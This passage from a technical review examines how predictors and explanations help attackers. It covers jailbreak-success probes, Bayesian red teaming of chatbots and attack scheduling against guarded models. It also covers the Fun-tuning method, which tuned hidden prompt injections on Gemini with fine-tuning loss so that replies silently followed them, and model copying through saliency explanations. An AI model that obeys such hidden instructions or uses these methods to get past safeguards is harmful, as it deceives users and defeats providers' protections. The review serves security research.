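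The probes did much worse on kinds of jailbreak that were absent from their training data. Kirch and colleagues left out each of the ten most successful kinds in turn, and average accuracy on the missing kind was typically below 70% and often below 50%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety tuning, for which the probes did consistently better. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

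Accuracy below 50% is worse for an attacker than no prediction. It means that features associated with success in the familiar kinds of jailbreak were associated with failure in the new kind, so the probe would tend to rank the best candidates last. An attacker looking for a new kind of jailbreak therefore cannot rely on a probe trained on the old kinds.

Even the results on familiar kinds of jailbreak may overstate the probe's ability. On the Mistral model, the median kind succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the kind of jailbreak and learning which kinds usually work, even if it couldn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones of the same kind. Kirch and colleagues included every kind in both the training and test data, so this test cannot separate the two abilities.

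Successes are also much rarer in practice than in a balanced test. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median kind of attack succeeded 4% of the time. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidates with that success rate and a probe that correctly classifies 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures. The probe would select 32 of the 40 candidates that would work, but also 192 of the 960 that would fail. About one in seven of the selected candidates would work, compared with one in 25 without the probe. That would cut the number of queries per success by more than two-thirds, but only if the probe could tell successes from failures within a single kind of attack.

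### Choosing the next test

A predictor can also learn during the search. A statistical model can use the target's replies to estimate which inputs come closer to the goal and choose what to send next. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied this method to chatbots in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and they wanted to find as many varied faults as possible with a limited number of queries.

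Their method starts with a large pool of candidate messages. It sends a random sample to the target, and a judge scores each reply for offensiveness. A Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar inputs have similar scores, then gives every untested message a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty is lower for messages that are more similar to those already tested.

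The next message to send is the one with the largest expected improvement, EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)], where f(x) is the unknown score of message x, f⁺ is the score to beat, and E is the average over the possible values of f(x). Suppose the score to beat is 0.5. A message that will almost certainly score 0.4 has an expected improvement of nearly zero. A message that is equally likely to score 0 or 0.8 has the same average score, but its expected improvement is half of 0.3, or 0.15, so it is the better test. Each batch of results is used to update the Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for messages that resembled earlier successes, which kept the method from finding the same fault repeatedly.

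They tested the method on BlenderBot-3B, an early open chatbot, with a budget of 20,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of queries that produced an offensive reply for each of five pools of messages. One comparison method ignores the target and sends the most offensive messages.

| Pool of messages | Random choice | Most offensive messages | Predictor | Predictor that also uses message offensiveness |
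|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom, a language model | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| Written by OPT-66B, a language model | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% |

In the Bloom pool, the predictor found about 2,060 faults, compared with 160 for random choice. Sending the most offensive messages would have achieved most of that gain without a predictor, because offensive messages tend to draw offensive replies. Adding the predictor to that method made a clear difference in the two pools written by language models and almost none in the other three.

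The predictor helped more when the obvious cue was missing. Lee and colleagues removed the offensive messages from the Bloom pool and ranked the rest. Then 6.4% of the combined method's queries found faults, compared with 3.1% for ranking by offensiveness alone. A version that could also replace words in the messages reached 15.6%. It uses a second predictor to estimate which edits will raise the score, so it does nearly the same job as a learned explainer, but it also has many more possible messages to choose from.

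The more recent *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains its predictor on the results of earlier tests of other models. If those models tended to fail two questions together, a new model's failure on one raises the forecast chance that it will fail the other. Among the questions that the new model will probably fail, the method tests the one with the most uncertain forecast.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors on 48% of the reasoning questions chosen in this way, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. For school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. Huang and colleagues also had a language model write new questions modelled on the likely failures. GPT-5 got 18.9% of the reasoning questions written with this guidance wrong, compared with 5.1% of those written without it. The guidance made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 33.0% of the guided questions wrong and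 30.3% of the unguided ones.

These failures were wrong answers, not jailbreaks, so the findings do not show that earlier test results would help an attacker as much. The choice of earlier models also matters. When the researchers used similar methods to estimate a model's overall error rate, results from unsuitable models made the estimate up to 100 times less accurate.

Attackers can also use prediction more coarsely, to choose between known kinds of attack. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of ordering 30 published attacks when a tester has only five attempts per harmful request. Ranking the attacks by their past success on 50 other requests jailbroke GPT-5.2 on 77% of requests. GPT-4o reached 55% by ordering the attacks without past results, using only the request and short descriptions of the attacks and the target. A general chatbot with no training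 on the target could therefore provide much of the benefit of past results.

An arbitrary order reached only 19% on GPT-5.2, but a different arbitrary order might have done better. The study seems to have used much the same order throughout. On another target, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the arbitrary order succeeded for 15% of requests at the first attempt and 72% by the third. If every request had its own random order, the second and third attempts would each add at most about 15 percentage points.

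Rankings also became outdated when the safeguards changed. After the researchers added Llama Guard, a separate model that screens for unsafe content, the original ranking's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%, and its top attack dropped out of the top ten. Combining GPT-4o's advice with feedback from earlier attempts raised the rate to 34.6%, less than half of the original. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the added safeguard, and a smaller part from the outdated ranking. Getting feedback also requires the searcher to query the protected system. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which learns by trial which style of attack suits a target, likewise outperformed an earlier method only when it was allowed enough queries to learn.

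### Prompt injection and signals from the provider

For prompt injection, a model needs to predict whether the target will obey the hidden instruction. A refusal predictor may not help, because the instruction can be harmless in itself, such as one to recommend a particular food. Estimating the target's response privately is especially valuable to attackers because they often never see the reply.

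Providers can accidentally give attackers an estimate of how close an input is to producing the desired text. Some interfaces to closed models do this by returning the probability of each word in a reply. Several companies have responded by returning only a few of these probabilities or none. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found a similar signal in Google's fine-tuning service, which let customers train Gemini models further on their own examples. After each training step, the service reported the loss, here the gap between the model's output and the example's. Customers normally use the loss to check whether training is working, but an attacker could use it to compare different versions of a hidden instruction.

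Labunets and colleagues tested this with 40 prompt injections from a public benchmark, hidden in material such as web pages and code. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply carried out the hidden instruction without mentioning it, since a mention would alert the user. For each injection, they searched for added text that made the model more likely to obey, guiding the search with either the reported loss or random numbers.

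| Target | Original injections | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

Guidance from the loss accounts for only a little over half of the improvement on each model. Random guidance also helped, partly because the researchers kept the most successful version of each injection from all rounds of the search.

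Success also depended on the injection's purpose. Attempts to send users to a fake password-reset site worked for only about 10% to 20% of examples. The attacks cost less than $10 in total but were slow, taking about 15 hours per example on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google's earlier tests had lower success rates, 0% to 9% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, despite internal access and 15 million queries. But Google was looking for text that would work in many situations, while Labunets and colleagues tailored theirs to one example at a time.

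Some of the injections also transferred between Gemini versions. Those made on Gemini 1.0 Pro succeeded 56.0% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 29.5% for the original injections. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash they succeeded 86.5% of the time, but injections made with random guidance reached 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the newer model may be better at following instructions, including hidden ones. They did not use Gemini 2.0 Flash's own loss to guide the injections, so the test does not show whether it would have been more useful.

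The researchers told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025 Google restricted the fine-tuning settings that the attack relied on, so customers could no longer match a reported loss to an individual input. Google could not remove the signal entirely without making the service worse for honest customers, who need to track their training. Monitoring for the attack would have been hard because its fine-tuning jobs looked like ordinary ones. The repeated, near-identical queries that Eykholt and colleagues suggest watching for would have appeared in the training service, not in the chatbot's logs.

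An attacker doesn't need a separate predictor if a generator can learn directly from the target. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that learned to write attacks through repeated practice against other models. On a set of indirect prompt injections from a 2025 challenge, its attacks had a higher average success rate than those written by people or by GPT-5.5 without such training. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on the models it had trained against. A developer can let a generator practise on its own models for as long as it likes, but an outsider training one against a closed model can make only a limited number of queries.

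## Explanations that leak information about a classifier

Google's fine-tuning service accidentally gave attackers a useful signal, and other services deliberately give customers a similar one by explaining their answers. A photo-tagging app might highlight the pixels that led it to the tag "cat", and a bank's credit model might list the details that counted against an applicant. These are post-hoc explanations, which software produces after a classifier has made its decision, usually because the classifier is too complicated for people to read.

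For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it affects the answer. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) defines the simplest kind as |∂f_c(x)/∂x|, where f_c(x) is the classifier's score for class c on image x. This is the size of the gradient that a white-box attacker uses to decide how to alter an image. The table describes the main methods that researchers have tested in attacks.

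| Explanation | How software produces it |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one |
| Guided Backpropagation | Calculates the gradient but discards negative signals inside the network |
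| Grad-CAM | Combines gradients at an inner layer into a coarse map of regions |
| LIME | Runs the classifier on altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to its answers |
| SHAP | Estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features |

The first five methods need access to the classifier's internals, so the service has to run them and send the customer the result. Anyone with black-box access can run LIME or SHAP, but both methods need many queries.

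### Rebuilding a model from its gradients

A model's weights determine its gradients, so an explanation that shows a gradient reveals part of the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts with the simplest case, a linear model f(x) = w · x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. If one input value changes, the score changes by that amount times the value's weight, so the gradient is w itself. A single explanation therefore reveals the whole model. Without explanations, copying such a model for digit images of 28 by 28 pixels would take 784 queries, one for each weight.

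They then proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0). Each of its h hidden units is either on or off for a given image. As long as the same units stay on, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient does not change. When a small step switches one unit on or off, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ or its negative, which reveals that unit's weights. An outsider can use these jumps to recover an exactly equivalent network in about h log h queries, if the units' weights are linearly independent. With ordinary queries, which return only the output, the outsider would need about d times as many, where d is the number of pixels.

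Explanations reduce the number of queries needed because each gradient contains one number for every pixel. Someone without explanations could estimate the same numbers by changing each pixel in turn and recording the effect, but that would take about d queries instead of one, where d is the number of pixels.

Milli and colleagues also tested deeper networks, for which they had no proof. They trained copies to match the target's outputs, with or without its gradients. For a small network that reads digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For the same design trained on small colour photographs, the copy needed 100 queries rather than 10,000. Gradients saved less on two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, cutting the queries needed for 75% accuracy to about a tenth. They helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy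 VGG11, so an attacker who guesses the target's design wrongly may lose most of the benefit.

Milli and colleagues measured only the copies' accuracy, not whether attacks on them would transfer to the target. Copies trained to match gradients may be better surrogates than their accuracy suggests, because attacks transfer when the copy's gradients align with the target's.

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. In one study, attackers without any real training images copied a photo classifier by sending it artificial images. The copy took 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy with gradients, compared with 20 million without them. Even 2.5 million queries would be too many for most attackers.

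Some services instead provide counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar input that would get a different answer. A rejected applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, a copy made with counterfactual explanations matched a census-record classifier's answers about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. For some simple types of model, such as decision trees, these explanations can be enough to make an exact copy. They also show an attacker how to edit an input to get a different answer, although the applicant may not be able to fake a higher income.

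### Fewer queries to fool an image classifier

*On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help attackers alter images so that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, gets them wrong. The attacker could not see the classifier's weights but received an explanation with each answer.

An attacker without explanations can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly in many random directions and recording how the score responds. Averaging these probes gives roughly the right direction, but the estimate is very noisy because an image has so many pixels. Quan and colleagues biased the probes towards the direction given by the explanation, using a number λ between 0 and 1 to set how random they are. The probes are completely random at λ = 1 and all follow the explanation at λ = 0.

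They measured the noise by the total variance of the estimated gradient:

- at λ = 1, total variance = ((n + 1)/B) ‖∇f(x)‖²
- at λ = 0, total variance = 0

Here ∇f(x) is the true gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖ is its length, n is the number of values in the image and B is the number of probes. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With 100 random probes, the variance would be about 31 times the squared length of the gradient, so the estimate would be mostly noise. If every probe points in the direction given by the explanation, they all give the same result and the variance is zero.

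A consistent estimate can still be wrong. Quan and colleagues define its bias as the squared distance between the average estimate and the true gradient:

bias = (1 − λ)² ‖∇f(x)‖² (1 − cos²θ)

In this formula, θ is the angle between the explanation and the true gradient. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and there is no bias. If the attacker relies entirely on the explanation, the bias is 19% of the gradient's squared length when cos θ is 0.9 and 99% when cos θ is 0.1. At 0.1, the estimate contains almost nothing useful. An attacker can send more probes to reduce the variance, but this does not reduce the bias.

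The results show both effects. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 1,000 and 8,000 queries when the attacker used the explanation directly as a search direction. The classifier returned probabilities in one test and only its top label in the other.

| Explanation | Probabilities, 1,000 queries | Probabilities, 8,000 queries | Label only, 1,000 queries | Label only, 8,000 queries |
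|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Gradient | 76.7% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 100% |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7% | 26.7% | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 76.3% |

Quan and colleagues estimate that with these three explanations, an attack needs about a tenth as many queries to reach the same success rate. When the classifier returned probabilities, however, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients stopped helping after the first 1,000 queries, while the attack without explanations kept improving. The researchers attribute this to bias. The label-only test allowed changes ten times as large and required the attack to produce a particular wrong answer, so the two tests' success rates are not comparable.

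The label-only test also included an earlier attack that took its gradients from five surrogate models. It succeeded 39.0% of the time within 8,000 queries, about twice the rate without explanations but well below the rate with any of the three explanations.

Oksuz and colleagues argue that studies should compare the same attacker with and without the explanation. They write the difference, which is the explanation's marginal uplift, as Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q), where M is the success of attack A, o is the target's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's other knowledge and Q is the query budget. Many studies also change the search method when they add the explanation, which exaggerates the explanation's effect. The table comes close to the recommended comparison, but Quan and colleagues tested only 100 images on a single classifier without special defences.

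Explanations were less consistently useful for copying models. On small colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach one level of accuracy by 84%. On chest X-rays and motion-sensor data, most explanations made little difference, and some made the copies of the X-ray classifier worse. Quan and colleagues found that the gradients for these two classifiers were tiny, which they attribute to overfitting, so the explanations contained little information.

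### Malware classifiers

Malware classifiers decide whether a program is malicious from a list of its features, such as the system functions it calls. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, attacked seven such classifiers and one digit classifier. Their basic attack changed features without considering whether they counted for or against the correct answer. The guided version used LIME or SHAP to find the features that counted for it and changed only those.

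The basic attack reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to about 21%, and the guided attack reduced it to about 8%, a further drop of 13.4 percentage points. The guided attack's advantage varied widely between classifiers. Accuracy on one tree-based malware classifier was 56% under the basic attack and 27% under the guided attack, but a neural network trained on the same data fell only from 12.1% to 11.7%. Four classifiers got every altered sample wrong under the guided attack.

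The explanations were sometimes mistaken. Amich and Eshete estimated that 36% of the changes in the basic attack pushed the classifier towards the correct answer. Guidance should have eliminated such changes, but about 16% remained. The researchers attribute this to errors in LIME and SHAP, which also give slightly different results each time they run. Amich and Eshete used the same methods to judge which changes were mistakes, so the true percentages could be different.

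These attacks altered lists of features rather than working programs. A real attacker would also have to make sure the altered malware still worked. Amich and Eshete also did not compare the number of queries. LIME and SHAP run the target on many altered inputs, so an attacker who has to produce the explanations may use more queries than the guidance saves. If the service provides the explanations, it does those runs itself.

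In *XSUB*, Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024) used SHAP to attack image classifiers with a fixed number of queries per image. Replacing one pixel fooled a classifier of small photographs up to 80% of the time, but only when they greatly exaggerated the new pixel's values.

### What noise and coarser explanations cost

A service can alter its explanations before customers see them. According to the bias formula, this makes evasion harder if the change turns the explanation away from the true gradient. Such a change necessarily makes the explanation less faithful for a customer who wants the gradient itself, but a customer who only wants to know which part of a picture mattered may lose much less.

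A service can make an explanation coarser by reporting how strongly each pixel matters but not whether brightening it would raise or lower the score. This weakened the attacks of Quan and colleagues but didn't stop them. Gradient-based maps without the signs still cut the number of queries by a factor of two to five, compared with about ten for the full maps. Grad-CAM's regional maps leaked less information. In the label-only test, using them directly as a search direction worked worse than having no explanation. But in the test with probabilities, they cut queries by a factor of two to three when the attacker trained a surrogate to reproduce both the target's answers and its Grad-CAM maps. A coarse map can therefore still leak information to an attacker who knows how the service makes it.

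Adding random noise to explanations does not necessarily protect a model. SmoothGrad adds noise to copies of the image and then averages the results, which removes most of the noise's effect. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was practically as useful as plain gradients for copying a model. If a service instead adds fresh noise to each finished explanation, an attacker can request the same explanation repeatedly and average the replies.

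Differential privacy sets a formal limit on what noisy outputs can reveal. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *XRAND*, use a version called local differential privacy. A randomised method A satisfies it if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output O,

Pr[A(x) = O] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(x′) = O].

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one input as for another. At ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000, which guarantees very little.

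Nguyen and colleagues designed a defence against an attack on malware classifiers that learn partly from files submitted by users. The attacker adds up many SHAP explanations to find the features that the classifier most strongly associates with harmless software. They then submit harmless files containing a chosen combination of those features, so that the classifier learns to label any file with that combination as harmless, including malware. The defence randomly swaps some of the top features in the explanations with lower-ranked ones, favouring swaps that reduce the explanation's accuracy least. When 1% of the training files were poisoned, the defence cut the attack's success on one classifier from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. On a second classifier, it reduced success to 5.3% at ε = 10. The formal guarantee is so weak at ε = 10 that the protection probably came from scrambling the particular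 features this attack needed.

The defence appeared to make the explanations only slightly less faithful to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues removed the top 20% of features named by an explanation and measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. The altered explanations scored about as well as the originals. This test is lenient because the top 20% is about 470 of the 2,351 features, while the defence moves only around ten, mostly to positions well within that group. An analyst who reads only the top ten would notice a larger loss. The experiments covered poisoned training data, so they do not show whether the defence would stop someone from altering a file to evade a finished classifier.

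Developers can also apply differential privacy while training the classifier, so that its behaviour reveals little about any one training record. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites tests in which this severely reduced the fidelity of explanations for many types of model and data. In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020), Patel, Shokri and Zick made the explanations themselves private, and found that stronger privacy for the underlying model made the explanations worse. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) concludes that common explanation methods are unsuited to privately trained models. It proposes training the model normally and adding calibrated noise to the finished saliency map.

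Private training protects the people in the training data, but an accurate gradient map of the trained classifier still shows an attacker how to change its answer. Milli and colleagues said it was unclear whether differential privacy could prevent someone from copying a model through its explanations. DAIS's *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels*, a project summary from IBM and UCLA researchers, proposes a version of differential privacy that limits how much explanations help an attacker estimate the gradient. The summary says that the explanations remain faithful but gives no figures.

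The evidence on defences against other attacks is mixed. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested adding noise, clipping extreme scores and masking on 15 explanation methods. These changes reduced leaks about which images were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations' usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average. But Oksuz and colleagues describe another study in which altering the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point. They conclude that no single defence works against every attack. Withholding explanations would not fully prevent attacks either, because an attacker can produce some kinds of explanation from the target's ordinary answers.

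### Computed and estimated explanations

In these attacks, software calculated the explanations from the target classifier's weights or fitted them to its actual outputs. A gradient is exact for the input being explained, while LIME and SHAP produce approximations by running the classifier again on altered versions of that input. Each explanation therefore gives the attacker new information about the classifier, often as much as many ordinary queries would.

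A learned explainer estimates the effect of an edit without running the target on the edited text, so it may be wrong, and querying it again will not correct a systematic error. Its predictions about text edits are also not gradients, so the formulas of Quan and colleagues do not apply to them. The tenfold reduction in queries came from accurate information about the target, and a learned explainer can provide a comparable reduction only if its estimates are accurate enough.

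A provider of computed explanations can limit requests, add noise or switch the explanations off, but these controls don't work on a learned explainer that an attacker has downloaded.

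## How learned explainers predict the effect of editing an input

To train an explainer to predict the effect of an edit, researchers first make thousands of edits and run the target on the input before and after each one. Li and colleagues write each result as a short statement of whether the output would change and, if so, to what (for example, that it would change to C). They then train a language model to produce this statement from only the input and the deleted part.

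The training makes this loss as small as possible:

L = −E[log p(e | x, s)]

Here x is the input, s is the deleted part, e is the correct statement, p(e | x, s) is the probability the explainer gives that statement, and E is the average over the training examples. A correct statement given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged, while one given 0.9 adds only 0.11. The loss rewards only correct forecasts, so an explainer can do well without describing how the target reached its answer.

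### Predicting the effect of a hint

Li and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. They added a hint to each question, naming one of the four options at random. Their main target was Qwen3-8B.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, option B is Canberra, and the hint names option C, Sydney. If Qwen answers C with the hint and B without it, the correct statement is that removing the hint would change the output to B. If Qwen answers B both times, the correct statement is that the output would remain B.

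The explainer receives the question and the hint but neither of Qwen's answers. It must predict which option Qwen would choose without the hint and whether removing the hint changes Qwen's answer. A prediction is an exact match only if both parts are right. The table also shows how often the explainer correctly predicted the option Qwen chose without the hint, whether or not it was right about the change.

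| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 63.8% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 8.1% | 15.5% |

Training made the largest difference. The untrained Qwen model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint changed the answer in roughly half of the examples.

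Each model also predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence of privileged access. The advantage was 25 percentage points for Qwen but only 7 for Llama. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the target models received different hints. A hint that often changed one model's answers did not suit the other.

Part of the Qwen explainer's advantage may come from being able to answer the question itself when it predicts which option Qwen would choose without the hint. A Llama explainer has to learn from the training data which questions Qwen gets wrong. The Qwen explainer does have information that a different model lacks, but that information may be more about how Qwen answers exam questions than about how it responds to hints.

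Li and colleagues found similar advantages when explainers forecast the effect of altering a model's internal activity. In another test, explainers described which kinds of text activate particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. That model scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77.0. Qwen scored 70.3, and a Llama model almost nine times as large scored at most 74.1. Explainers generally scored higher when their internal activity was more like the target's. If the same holds for forecasts about edits, someone with a close relative of a closed model might share some of the closed model's privileged access. However, the explainers in this test received the target's internal activity as part of their input, which only someone with white-box access could supply.

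### When the model changes during training

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so the training labels may come to describe an earlier version. *Introspective Coupling* examined which version the finished explanations fit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and added a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour:

L = (explanation loss) + λ · (drift from the original answers)

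A larger λ penalizes drift more heavily. The penalty reduced drift but did not eliminate it, so for some inputs the correct explanation of the trained model differed from the correct explanation of the original.

On those inputs, the trained model's explanations fit its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of people in Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals, even though every label described its old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fit the original model better.

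To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on correct explanations of the changed model. The copy's explanations were right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model's explanations of itself.

The labels could also come from a different model. The researchers replaced Qwen's labels with those of a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The trained Qwen model's explanations still fit its own behaviour better than that of either original model, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, the researchers taught Qwen answers to nonsense science questions without any explanations. For 90.5% of these questions, and 79.8% of similar questions it had never seen, Qwen correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint.

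An experiment on the model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. The researchers copied this activity from one prompt into another at many positions and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 in the original. The trained model therefore seems to produce its explanations partly from the same internal activity that produces its answers.

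The conditions for this effect are still unclear. The researchers' main hypothesis is that the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. But faster training strengthened the effect, even though it made the model drift further. When they trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a limited number of new ones, the effect appeared only at a rank of 96 or more. The rank sets how many weights LoRA adds.

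Predicting refusals was the hardest of the three tasks. The edit removed a description of the user's role, such as a teacher preparing health materials. Removing it almost never turned an answer into a refusal, so the explainer never learned to predict that change. The researchers also note that safety-trained models tend to refuse nearly every adversarial prompt, whatever the stated role. An explainer trained on such a model can score well by always predicting no change, which limits what an attacker could learn from it.

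### Edits to real conversations

A hint is short and easy to spot. In a real conversation, many details could affect the answer, and nobody knows in advance which one matters. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such details. It has four steps:

1. The pipeline runs the target on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real chatbot conversations from a public collection called WildChat, and collects 30 responses to each.
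2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a response shows the behaviour.
3. The investigator tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target responds afresh to each edited version, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
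4. A judge model rates how well the results support the investigator's explanation. Evaluation data must score at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite its parameter names, the function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than the first value, then adds the second. With 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

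Renaming the parameters "upper" and "lower" reduced the error rate to 57%, and renaming them "range" and "offset" reduced it to 20%. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did reduced it only to 73%, and removing the surrounding script made little difference. The names together seem to have led Gemma to answer as if the parameters were the limits of a range, even when it had done the arithmetic correctly.

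CHIVE turns these experiments into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. CHIVE counts a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discards results in between. Renaming Gemma's parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigator thought those edits were worth testing.

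The gap between the thresholds makes the labels less likely to be wrong by chance, but it also excludes borderline cases. With 30 responses before and after an edit, the measured change has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so a true effect of 30 points could easily be measured as 15 or 45. The researchers then filtered out claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not recur in a second test, which cut Gemma's claims from 4,433 to 1,294. A predictor's score on the remaining claims is weak evidence of how well it detects small effects.

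Evaluation data cost about $1.90 per investigation. For training data, the researchers used fewer edits and only 10 responses per prompt, which cut the cost to about $0.90. The 28,330 training investigations of Qwen3-8B cost about $26,000, not counting the cost of running Qwen. Each investigation used five to eight edits, so the edited prompts alone required roughly 1.4 to 2.3 million responses from Qwen.

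### Forecasts from transcripts, internal activity and training

Karvonen and colleagues first tested whether information about the target's internal activity improves forecasts. A general chatbot received a transcript, the behaviour's usual frequency and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some tests it could also use one of three tools for reading the target's internal activity: an activation oracle, which answers questions about it; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes it in prose; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it down into labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for each combination on Gemma's 1,294 claims.

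| Chatbot | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any chatbot's forecasts, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools usually described both the detail being edited and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge found that the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered. This tool also tended to push Claude towards forecasting no effect, which made Claude more accurate on false claims and less accurate on true ones.

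The test shows that a chatbot with no training on the target can make fairly good forecasts from a transcript, although the investigator had already found a promising edit for it to judge. It does not show that white-box access is useless for predicting edits, because the chatbots could only read the internal activity. They could not change it, since that would have come close to running the experiment.

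The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model received its own transcript and a claim, then answered yes or no. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training. This also held on prompts from a different source, an automated tool that tests models in long, staged scenarios.

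The small model therefore gained a skill that the strong general model already had. Training gave it a slight advantage over Claude only on the unfiltered claims, where the two Qwen models scored 0.015 and 0.033 higher. The advantage came mainly from behaviours with vague causes, on which the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Claude 0.822. Training on a target may therefore be most useful for learning quirks that a reader could not infer from the transcript.

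The training also carried over to hints, which it had not included. In one test, users asked for a moral judgement and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always forecast that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards it forecast a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model forecast too few changes. Even after training, it forecast a change in only 11% of the cases where the opinion mattered and in none of those where it didn't. Its AUROC was much better than its yes-or-no answers suggest.

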